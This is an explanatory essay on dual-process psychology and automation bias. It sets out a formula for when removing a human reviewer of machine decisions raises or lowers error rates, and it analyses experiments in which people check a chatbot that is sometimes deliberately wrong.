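# Dual-process judgement and error rates when human review is removed from decisions

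## Fast and slow thinking, and the ways to divide a decision between person and machine

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people judge and decide using two kinds of mental processing. Quick, intuitive processing supplies answers with little effort, and slow, deliberate processing can examine those answers and replace them. Organisations build a comparable check into their procedures. For example, a loan officer looks at a credit score before the bank turns the applicant down, a doctor reads through a prescription that software has filled in, and an official signs the letter that stops someone's benefit. As machines take over parts of this work, some organisations remove the human reviewer, and others keep the reviewer but leave them too little time to review.

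Even if deliberation catches hasty mistakes, the theory alone does not imply that errors will rise when human review is removed. The machine may make fewer mistakes than the person did, and a human reviewer does not always deliberate. Testing whether errors rise requires some vocabulary from the psychology of reasoning and the study of how people work with automated equipment, two fields that developed largely apart.

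### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but the answer that first comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The arithmetic is easy, and anyone who checks the first answer finds the mistake in a few seconds.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this puzzle with two similar ones to form the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and respondents have to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, though 100 comes to mind first. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and respondents have to say when it covered half the lake. The intuitive answer is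 day 24, but the correct one is day 47, because the patch doubled on the last day.

Frederick offers several observations as evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. The tempting answers far outnumber all other wrong ones. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. Respondents also did much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana cost 13 cents more, a version with no obvious answer, so they had to calculate. The observation most relevant to the review of machines is that people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong thought it was easier than those who got it right. Respondents who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent.

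Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. They solved 1.24 of the three problems on average. A third solved none and 17 per cent solved all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, fewer than half solved all three. Frederick describes the test as measuring an ability or disposition to think a question over and hold back the first response. A person can fail because she never doubts her first answer, or because she doubts it but cannot do the sum. A reviewer therefore needs both the inclination to check an answer and the competence to find a better one.

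Psychologists call fast processing Type 1 and slow processing Type 2. Many people know them as System 1 and System 2, labels that Keith Stanovich introduced in 1999 and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* later made famous. Stanovich has since stopped using these labels. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) explains that the labels suggest exactly two brain systems carry out all the processing, whereas Type 1 processing includes emotional reactions, conditioned associations, practised skills that have become automatic, and perhaps some inborn routines.

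Evans and Stanovich define the two types of thinking more narrowly than the popular picture does. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs when its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and rearrange information for a few seconds. Type 2 processing does load working memory, and it allows what they call cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes about the world. For example, someone checking the price of the ball supposes that it costs 10 cents, works out that the total would be $1.20, and rejects the supposition. The two types often also differ in speed, effort and conscious awareness, but these differences do not define them.

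On this account, Type 1 processing can also produce correct answers, as when a person with long and relevant experience recognises the right one at once. Type 2 processing can lead to errors, as when a person deliberates but searches one-sidedly for support. Some critics doubt that there are two distinct kinds of processing, but the terms remain useful for describing what a reviewer does or fails to do.

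### Intuition first, deliberation sometimes

Dual-process theorists disagree about how the two kinds of processing fit together. Steven Sloman and others proposed that both run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, prefer a default-interventionist model, in which Type 1 processing produces an answer first and Type 2 processing may then correct it. They argue that if both kinds always contributed, a person could not act until the slow one had finished. They also argue that working memory is too limited to use on every decision, so most behaviour has to rely on defaults.

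Experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, illustrate the model. Evans and two colleagues gave people premises stating that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Seventy-one per cent accepted the invalid conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. When an argument of the same form concluded that some millionaires are not rich, 10 per cent accepted it. Later experimenters put people under time pressure, or made them hold other material in memory while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell and belief bias grew, whereas people would be expected to guess more or less at random if the extra load had only made the task harder. A hurried reviewer would probably also rely more on whether a conclusion looks right.

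According to Evans and Stanovich, difficulty, novelty and motivation must combine before a person deliberates, committing working memory to the problem. Deliberation also depends on ability, a habit of distrusting first answers, and how right an intuition feels. People who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. Without a reason to deliberate, people act as "cognitive misers" and use as little mental effort as they can. They may, for example, swap a hard question for an easier one, as when a parent judges the danger of an activity by how vividly an accident comes to mind.

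Saving effort by accepting the default is sensible most of the time. Nobody could deliberate over every choice, and the default is usually good enough when a person's experience fits the case. Problems arise when the default is wrong but doesn't feel wrong.

### When the first answer comes from a machine

A decision aid is a machine that gives a person alerts, suggestions or recommendations, which a cognitive miser can use to avoid thinking a problem through. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term automation bias for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of searching for evidence and weighing it oneself. This closely resembles the bat-and-ball error, except that the answer of ten cents comes from the respondent's own intuition, while a machine's recommendation comes with a track record, and deferring to a good track record can be reasonable.

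*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, defines two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. An omission error occurs when a person fails to notice a problem because the machine failed to detect it, as when a writer types "form" for "from" and sends the letter because the spelling checker underlined nothing. A commission error occurs when a person follows the machine's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a driver might follow the navigation system into a one-way street, past a clearly visible no-entry sign.

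The driver may not have looked at the sign, or he may have seen it and trusted the navigation system instead. Skitka designed part of her research to distinguish between these two errors. The difference matters in practice because a prompt to look might help a driver who did not look, whereas a driver who discounts what he sees needs a better idea of how far to trust the machine.

Complacency is a related failing that writers often conflate with automation bias. In the study of automation, it means poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, as when a night guard whose alarm has never failed gradually stops checking the camera screens. Complacency concerns how people spread their attention over time, often long before anything goes wrong, whereas automation bias concerns how they use a machine's output, or the lack of it, when they decide. Complacency can produce an omission error, but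 a person who watches the machine carefully can still commit a commission error by believing its output. Skitka uses "complacency" more loosely, for a general slackness that people would show even without a machine, and she argues that omission errors are more than that.

### Four ways to divide a decision

For any decision that a machine could help to make, an organisation has roughly four options:

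1. Person alone. A doctor reads an X-ray and writes the report.
2. Person with machine advice. Software marks a suspicious area, and the doctor, who still has to reach a conclusion, takes the mark into account.
3. Machine with human reviewer. Software writes the report, and a doctor can change or stop it before it goes out.
4. Machine alone. Software writes the report and sends it.

Engineers and lawyers have proposed finer scales. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, describes a five-level scale from Monika Simmler and Ruth Frischknecht. At the first level, the machine advises by offering options, as when a navigation system proposes routes and the driver picks one. At the second, it suggests an action and waits for approval, as when a thermostat proposes a new temperature for the householder to confirm. At the third, it acts unless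 a person vetoes the action. Van Rooy's example is a spam filter, which fits only loosely, because a filter has usually moved the message before anyone looks. At the fourth, the machine acts and then informs people, as when a security system locks a building's doors and notifies the staff. At the fifth, it acts without informing anyone, as when a survey drone flies over remote country.

A review step is a point at which a person can change or stop the machine's output before it takes effect, so confirmation and veto both count. A notice sent afterwards doesn't count because the machine has already acted alone, though it may help someone repair the damage.

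Approval and veto differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the householder is out or not paying attention, a thermostat that needs approval leaves the temperature unchanged, while one subject to veto changes it. This difference largely disappears if the householder gets used to pressing "confirm" without reading, because the change then goes ahead under either rule.

When a machine gives advice, a person still has to make the decision, whereas under human review the machine's output stands unless somebody objects. The two arrangements can look identical on a screen, with each showing a case, a recommendation and a button. Advice can also turn into review in practice, as users learn to accept whatever the machine recommends.

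### What the usual experiments compare

Most studies of automation bias compare a person alone with a person who has machine advice. In Skitka's first experiment, for example, eighty students watched simulated flight instruments and responded to events on them. Half had a monitoring aid that announced the events. The aid stayed silent for six events, and the students who had it missed many more of those six than the students without it. This design is well suited to testing whether an aid makes people less watchful. But Skitka ran no condition in which the aid responded to the events itself, so the experiment was not meant to measure what the students added to the aid.

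Other studies give every participant machine advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and compare participants' answers after right and wrong advice. This comparison shows how strongly people rely on the machine, but does not by itself show whether an organisation should keep human reviewers.

To know how removing a reviewer would change the error rate, one has to compare the machine with its reviewer against the machine alone, and a demonstration of automation bias does not supply that comparison. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims for benefits and gets 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects 30 of those errors and misses 70. An experimenter who looked only at the wrong outputs would find that she followed bad advice 70 per cent of the time, but removing her would raise the number of errors from 70 to 100. If she also turns 50 of the 900 correct decisions into wrong ones, the total with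 her is 120, and removing her would lower it to 100. Neither result depends on how well she would have decided the claims without the software.

The sum also depends on how the reviewer handles each case, and a reviewer can approve cases without deliberating. Under the default-interventionist model, we should expect this in a routine job. The reviewer already has the machine's answer. If it looks plausible, as the last two hundred did, nothing about the case is difficult or new, so she has little reason to use working memory on it and signs. She is also unlikely to notice a lapse if she resembles Frederick's respondents who answered 10 cents and thought that nearly everybody would get the problem right.

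An experienced reviewer may also spot a faulty output without deliberating, through practised recognition, which is Type 1 processing. Another reviewer may think hard and only find reasons for the answer she already has. Evans and Stanovich cite an example from the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but only about one person in ten makes it. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them, yet when asked to explain their choice they appeal to the logic of the task. A reviewer who writes reasons beneath a machine's decision may likewise be justifying an answer she did not reach through those reasons.

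## What dual-process theories predict about removing a reviewer

Dual-process theories give a reason to expect more errors after an organisation removes a reviewer only if three premises hold. First, the review must engage Type 2 processing, because removing a reviewer who signs at a glance removes no deliberation. Second, deliberation must correct more of the machine's outputs than it spoils, because a reviewer can also talk herself out of a sound recommendation. Third, a person must be able to detect the machine's errors. For example, if a clerk mistypes a claimant's income and software calculates the benefit from the wrong figure, a reviewer who sees only that figure will not find the error, however long she thinks.

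### The error rate with and without review

How much correcting is enough depends on three rates. Let e be the machine error rate, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. Let f be the false override rate, the share of right outputs that she replaces with a wrong answer. Noticing an error but replacing it with another does not count as a catch.

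After review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs that she failed to put right, which make up e(1 − d) of all cases, and the right outputs that she spoiled, which make up (1 − e)f. The error rate with review is therefore:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review it is simply e. Review takes away e·d and adds (1 − e)·f, so removing it raises the error rate only if:

e·d > (1 − e)·f

Collecting the terms in e on the left gives e(d + f) > f, or:

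e > f / (d + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its right answers. She reduces total errors only if the machine's error rate is above 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11 per cent. If the machine errs in 5 per cent of cases, then in every 100 outputs she misses 3 of the 5 errors and overrides 4.75 of the 95 right answers, so the error rate rises from 5 to 7.75 per cent. If it errs in 20 per cent of cases, she misses 12 of the 20 errors and overrides 4 of the 80 right answers, so the error rate falls from 20 to 16 per cent. Her skill is the same in both cases, but she has fewer errors to catch when the machine is more accurate, and they no longer make up for the right answers she overrides.

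The benefits reviewer described earlier has a threshold of about 16 per cent. The machine's error rate was 10 per cent, below that threshold, so she spoiled more decisions than she corrected.

In practice the three rates probably move together. Engineers who improve a machine may remove its most obvious mistakes first, which would lower d along with e. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for errors, and she will then catch fewer of them but also make fewer correct decisions wrong. If she never changes anything, d and f are both zero, and removing her does not change the error rate.

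The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Wrongly stopping someone's benefit may do far more harm than wrongly paying it for another week. With the 5 per cent machine, the invented reviewer corrects 2 errors in every 100 cases and introduces 4.75. She still does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, at least two and a half times as harmful as those she introduces.

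### Asking for two answers to the same problem

Psychologists can test whether deliberation corrects more errors than it introduces, at least when people review their own intuitions. They ask people for an immediate answer to a problem, then show the problem again and let them think for as long as they like before answering a second time. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, ran four such experiments online with 419 participants in total.

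Each participant received eight base-rate problems and eight syllogisms. A typical base-rate problem describes a group of 995 accountants and 5 clowns, says that one member is funny, and asks whether that person is more likely to be an accountant or a clown. The stereotype suggests a clown, but the group sizes make an accountant more likely. In the syllogisms, a conclusion's believability could conflict with its logical validity, as in the belief-bias experiments described earlier. Half of the problems contained such a conflict, and in the other half intuition and logic led to the same answer.

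The experiments differed in how they kept people from deliberating before the first answer. In one, Bago and De Neys only asked for the first answer that came to mind. In another, they set a three-second deadline, about as long as a separate group had needed just to read a problem and click. In a third, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots while they gave their first answer, which takes up working memory that deliberation needs. The last experiment combined the deadline with the memory task.

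The default-interventionist model implies that people who end with the right answer to a conflict problem will usually have started with the wrong one. Averaged over the four experiments, the answers to these problems fell out as follows:

| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
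| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common outcome, giving the tempting answer and keeping it, fits the model. But of the correct final answers, 74.8 per cent on the base-rate problems and 87.6 per cent on the syllogisms had been correct from the start. Neither the deadline nor the dots made correct first answers rarer. Guessing does not explain them well, because first answers were correct far more often on the problems without a conflict, and most participants showed the same pattern from one problem to the next.

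Deliberation corrected more answers than it spoiled, but by a small margin. Errors fell from about 67 to 60 per cent on the base-rate problems and from about 54 to 52 per cent on the syllogisms. In terms of the formula, participants corrected about 15 per cent of their wrong first answers to the base-rate problems and spoiled about 10 per cent of the right ones. On the syllogisms the figures were roughly 11 and 8 per cent. Both pairs give a threshold of around 40 per cent, so deliberation helped only because first answers were wrong more often than that. A reviewer with the same rates would increase the errors of any machine that was right in more than about 60 per cent of cases.

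That comparison is only a rough guide to how people review machines. The participants earned at most half a dollar for the session and had nothing to consult except the problem, whereas a professional reviewer may have a file, training and something to lose from a mistake. People may also find it easier to doubt a machine than to doubt themselves. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a second look is worth the effort.

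Other experiments had similar results. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) limited people's ability to deliberate on a wide range of classic problems, in what De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) describes as one of the largest studies on reasoning bias. Average accuracy fell, but only from 62 to 52 per cent. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* (2023) extended the two-answer method to simpler tasks, including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In these tasks too, people who finished with the right answer had often given it immediately.

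Given these findings, hurrying a reviewer may increase errors less than the default-interventionist model suggests, because she catches some mistakes without slow thought. Removing her altogether, however, lets through the mistakes she would have caught quickly as well as those she would have caught by thinking slowly.

### Does deliberation have answers of its own?

De Neys used such findings to attack what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the logical answer when intuition and logic conflict. He also argues that exclusivity cannot explain how people know when to start deliberating. If intuition does not suggest the logical answer at all, a person has nothing to compare with her first impression, so she would have to deliberate to find out whether she needed to. Adding an automatic "System 3" to compare the two answers does not help, because deliberation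 would first have to supply one of them.

In his own hybrid model, intuition can offer several competing answers, including ones that theorists used to reserve for deliberation. Practice puts them there. Children work out ratios laboriously at school, and many adults then have a feel for them. Each intuitive answer has a strength between 0 and 1, and a person's uncertainty depends on how close the two strongest are:

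U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

If one answer has a strength of 0.9 and its rival 0.2, uncertainty is 0.3 and the person probably goes with the stronger answer. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.8, uncertainty is 0.9. When uncertainty passes a threshold, the person starts to deliberate, which changes the strengths, and stops when uncertainty drops back below it.

De Neys's model extends easily to people who check machines, though he did not design it for them. A reviewer begins to deliberate when something in the case suggests a different answer from the machine's. An experienced pharmacist may feel at once that a dose is too high for a child, while a trainee who has never learned the usual range feels no conflict and approves it. On this view, reviewers' earlier practice matters more than how long they spend on each case. Automating routine cases could therefore weaken later reviewers, if people used to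 acquire their intuitions from those cases.

In one of the 34 commentaries printed with the article, Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi, who study how people monitor their own thinking, objected that the model does not explain the deliberation threshold and implies that a person who remained uncertain would never stop thinking. In Ackerman's own account, people accept lower confidence as time passes, and beyond a certain limit they give up or ask for help. If so, a reviewer with a queue of cases could approve a doubtful output because she had run out of patience.

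Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, criticised the experiments behind both the old models and the new one because setting one mental process against another reveals little about how either works alone. Laboratory puzzles built to mislead may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reviewer handles ordinary cases, in which her intuition and the evidence mostly agree. Sherman and Klein (2023) found the default-interventionist framework too restrictive and proposed that researchers test, rather than assume, how far each process has the features of either system.

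In reply, De Neys noted that Stanovich and Evans, two founders of the traditional view, had stopped assuming exclusivity in their recent work. He had already conceded that no experiment can completely refute the assumption, since a defender can always claim that a little deliberation occurred before the deadline. He also agreed with several commentators that the model needs to account for outside prompts. An instruction to think again, or news that an earlier answer was wrong, can start deliberation without any inner conflict. A review step could be such a prompt if people still treat it as a reason to think after many cases.

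More radical critics doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that theories with a single kind of process can explain the same data. George Ainslie, in his commentary on De Neys's article, argued that speed, effort and emotion all vary by degrees. If they marked out two real systems, they should have natural breaks that occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, recommended abandoning dual-process theories. They argued that the failure to explain how System 2 is activated suggests that the two systems may not exist. Evans and Stanovich had replied that earlier critics were attacking a whole class of theories instead of any particular one, and that evidence from experiments, ability tests and neuroscience converges on the distinction.

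The practical question depends little on who is right about this. The error formula uses only the errors reviewers catch and the correct decisions they spoil, so it applies however many kinds of thinking people have. If effort comes in degrees, a reviewer can still put in too little of it. The critics do undermine the inference that an organisation has removed deliberation because it has removed human review, since that inference treats deliberation as a separate component located in the reviewer.

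### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

If reviewers catch many errors by intuition, it matters whose intuition is trustworthy. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting intuitive mistakes, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that skilled intuition requires two conditions.

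The environment must have high validity, meaning that the cues people can observe are stably related to what happens next. People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those relations, through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care satisfy both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they could not at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

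Stock pickers lack the first condition, because public information that predicted a share's future price would already be reflected in the price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true.

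Kahneman and Klein found no reliable inner sign that separates an intuition based on skill from one based on a crude shortcut. Confidence doesn't separate them, because it often reflects how consistent the information is more than how good it is. They add that expertise is usually uneven. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. An organisation that assigns an expert to review a machine therefore has to ask whether she has practised on the kind of error the machine makes, and whether anyone told her when she was wrong. Many review jobs lack that feedback, since a reviewer who approves a faulty output may never hear of it.

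### Clinical judgement against statistical formulas

Kahneman's scepticism about experts began with a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success at college or a return to crime. Kahneman and Klein recount that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

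Consistency is a large part of the explanation. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements and used it to predict new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model used only its clinician's own weighting of the test scores but applied it consistently, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days.

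Grove and four colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein warn against reading such results as proof that experts are inept. The tasks were mostly noisy or very complex, and the formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. None of the studies showed clinicians overlooking a strong, obvious cue that a formula had used. Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms clearly outperform people when cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and use them consistently, and when the task is so predictable that occasional lapses of attention are the main source of error.

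These studies compare a person alone with a machine alone. They support letting a formula replace a clinician, but they do not measure what happens when a clinician reviews the formula's output. Such review may not help even where the formula is often wrong, because weak cues can also make it hard for the clinician to tell which cases are wrong. If nothing she can see distinguishes those cases, she can only override at random. For a yes-or-no prediction, her catch rate then equals her false override rate, and the threshold f / (d + f) is one half. She would therefore improve the formula only if it were wrong more than half the time.

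The classic argument for letting people override a formula is that they may know facts it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema on a particular evening, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg and should disregard the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have entered the statistics, yet anyone who knows about one can see what it implies. A reviewer who intervened only in such cases would have a false override rate close to zero, and would therefore reduce errors even if the machine were very accurate.

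Reviewers find it difficult to override only the real exceptions. Suppose a formula gets 100 of 1,000 predictions wrong, and 10 of those errors are broken legs, real exceptions that the reviewer corrects. If she also sees imaginary broken legs in 10 of the 900 correct predictions, just over 1 per cent, and overrides them, she cancels the entire benefit. She may not notice these mistakes, because a baseless intuition can feel as compelling as a sound one. The argument for keeping a reviewer is strongest where an organisation can say in advance what counts as an exception, and weakest where reviewers may override whenever a case seems special.

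Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms must remain under human supervision, because an algorithm's performance can slip and the world can change. A formula fitted to last decade's borrowers may fail in a recession. This supervision means watching results over many cases, which doesn't require approving each output. They acknowledge that it is hard to maintain, since people become more passive when an algorithm is in charge.

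### When not checking is sensible

On a rational-effort account, a reviewer who signs without thinking is choosing how to spend limited time, rather than failing in some way. Jonathan Baron argued in his commentary on De Neys's article that it is often reasonable to stop thinking when it is making no progress or when the answer is not worth more time. It can also be reasonable to "outsource" the thinking to a professional, although one then has to judge who is trustworthy. The same reasoning applies to a machine with a good record, though Baron was not writing about machines.

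The verification cost is the time and effort needed to check an output independently. Leaving aside the risk of spoiling a right answer, a check is worthwhile if:

e·d·L > c

Suppose that L, the loss from an uncorrected error, is £100, that c, the cost of a check, is £5 of the reviewer's time, and that checking catches half of the errors. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, a check saves 50p on average, so the reviewer does better to skip it. If the machine is wrong once in five, a check saves £10 on average, so she should make it. Attention-based explanations of automation bias can also account for this pattern, since a person with several tasks can't attend to all of them at once.

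On this account, a reviewer is biased if she checks less than the burdens and benefits of checking justify. Accepting a wrong output now and then is not evidence of bias, because anyone who checks sparingly will miss some errors. Even a sensible reviewer may check too little from everyone else's point of view, because she bears the effort or the longer queue herself, while the loss from an error may fall on a patient or claimant she never meets. She may also misjudge e, particularly if nobody reports the machine's errors back to her.

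The table below extends these accounts to the review of machines, which psychologists did not devise them to explain. Their most useful disagreement is about time pressure. The default-interventionist model implies that it causes a large loss for nearly everyone, while the others imply that the loss depends on the reviewer's skill or on how she chooses what to check.

| Account | Novices and experts | Time pressure | Verification cost |
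|---|---|---|---|
| Default-interventionist | Novices must deliberate to catch errors; experts can also recognise familiar ones | Catches fall sharply, because reviewers stop deliberating | Higher cost leads reviewers to accept plausible outputs, even where a check would be worthwhile |
| Hybrid | Reviewers who have practised the relevant principles sense a conflict with a wrong output; others sense none | Catches fall less, because many right answers come at once | Cost matters mainly when a reviewer already feels uncertain; otherwise she never starts to check |
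| Skilled intuition | Experts catch more than novices only in a high-validity environment with good feedback; elsewhere experience mainly adds confidence | Experts in such an environment lose little; novices lose more | Experts can check cheaply where cues are clear; where cues are weak, even costly checks achieve little |
| Rational effort | Experts check more where skill makes checking cheaper or more effective; both check less as the machine proves reliable | Reviewers skip checks with a low expected benefit and keep those where errors are likely or serious | Checking falls as cost rises, and rises with the machine's error rate and the loss from an error |

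## Reasoning problems answered with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Frederick's puzzles show whether people check their own first answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven similar puzzles to test whether people check a chatbot's answers. In three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, most people could open a chat window running GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could question the chatbot or ignore it, and typed in the final answer themselves.

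This is a fairly direct test of the default-interventionist model because the chatbot's wrong answer is also the intuitive one, and participants who deliberate can reject it without outside information.

### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those without it solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with access solved 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

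The last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone also got more than half of the problems wrong, and many who followed a wrong answer would probably have reached it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. Participants opened the chatbot on only 53 per cent of the problems where it was wrong, so if it had no effect when they didn't open it, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

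Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Confidence did not reliably fall among people for whom the chatbot was wrong more often.

Even so, the chatbot helped on balance. It was wrong about half the time, so people with access to it solved roughly 51 per cent of the problems, compared with 45.8 per cent for people without it. On these figures, people would do better alone only if the chatbot were wrong on more than about 64 per cent of problems. This comparison doesn't show whether people with access did better than the chatbot would have alone.

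People overrode 20.2 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones. By the error formula, review at these rates reduces errors only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 27 per cent of the time (0.073 / (0.202 + 0.073)). The chatbot was wrong half the time, and review cut errors from 50 to about 44 per cent. If it had been wrong only 5 per cent of the time and people had overridden it at the same rates, review would have raised errors to about 11 per cent.

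Shaw and Nave do not make this calculation, which has two weaknesses. It covers only the problems on which people opened the chatbot, which may be the ones they found hardest, whereas a reviewer at work sees every output. It also counts every override of a wrong answer as a correction, but over all three experiments people followed 73.2 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, corrected 19.7 per cent, and replaced the other 7.1 per cent with a different wrong answer. If about a quarter of overrides of wrong answers failed in the first experiment too, the threshold for that experiment rises to around 33 per cent.

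The same calculation gives quite different thresholds for the other experiments:

| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Machine error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 27% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | 54% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 38% |
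| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 16% |

People followed wrong answers at similar rates in the three conditions without a time limit, payment or feedback, but the threshold ranges from 27 to 44 per cent. It varies mostly because people rejected right answers at different rates, which studies of over-reliance tend to neglect.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem. They opened the chatbot slightly less often than the rest, on 49.9 per cent of problems compared with 53.9 per cent, although Shaw and Nave had expected the time limit to make people rely on it more. Accuracy was lower under the time limit, by similar amounts whether or not the chatbot was available. It fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on a single problem that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, and from 51.9 to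 38.9 per cent on the others.

Time pressure made people much worse at correcting the chatbot. They corrected only 6.2 per cent of its wrong answers, about 12 points less than participants without time pressure. Failed overrides rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent, so hurried participants rejected wrong answers nearly as often as others did but seldom found the right one. The fall in corrections fits the default-interventionist model, while their continued doubt fits De Neys's view that people can sense a conflict before they deliberate. Some of the failed overrides may be missed deadlines, which Shaw and Nave scored as wrong answers. Missed deadlines may also partly explain why people followed right answers less often.

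In the third experiment, about half of the 450 online participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. This group overrode 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. They had evidently become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of all its answers. But they still solved only 45.5 per cent of the problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent of the problems they faced without it.

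The rational-effort account predicts this improvement, since payment makes an error more costly and feedback shows how often the chatbot is wrong. The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, because the same participants received both.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People with higher fluid intelligence, measured by a two-minute reasoning test, followed fewer of its wrong answers. People with a higher need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, consulted the chatbot less, but this trait did not reliably predict what people did once they had consulted it. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments, whether the chatbot was right had less effect on people with a higher need for cognition or higher fluid intelligence, and more effect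 on people with more trust in AI. These correlations do not show that training reviewers to trust a machine less would improve their judgement.

The experiments are a poor guide to how often reviewers miss errors at work. Shaw and Nave deliberately made half of the answers wrong, and participants had little reason to expect so many errors. The wrong answers also matched human intuition, which probably made them harder to notice than mistakes no person would make. Because the experimenters set the error rate, the use of GPT-4o matters mainly for how convincing the explanations were.

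The participants were not experts either, and most had little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while all four of the others gave experts tasks suited to their field. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) argues that the classic versions of the puzzles are overused, and questions whether they still measure whether people override an intuition in the moment. Shaw and Nave reworded the problems, which should reduce the effect of familiarity.

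### Does "cognitive surrender" explain anything new?

Shaw and Nave present their results as evidence for a theory with three systems. Their System 3 is artificial cognition, meaning automated reasoning outside the brain that responds to the person using it. (De Neys considered and rejected a different "System 3", which would be part of the mind.) Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using System 3. In cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the machine's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

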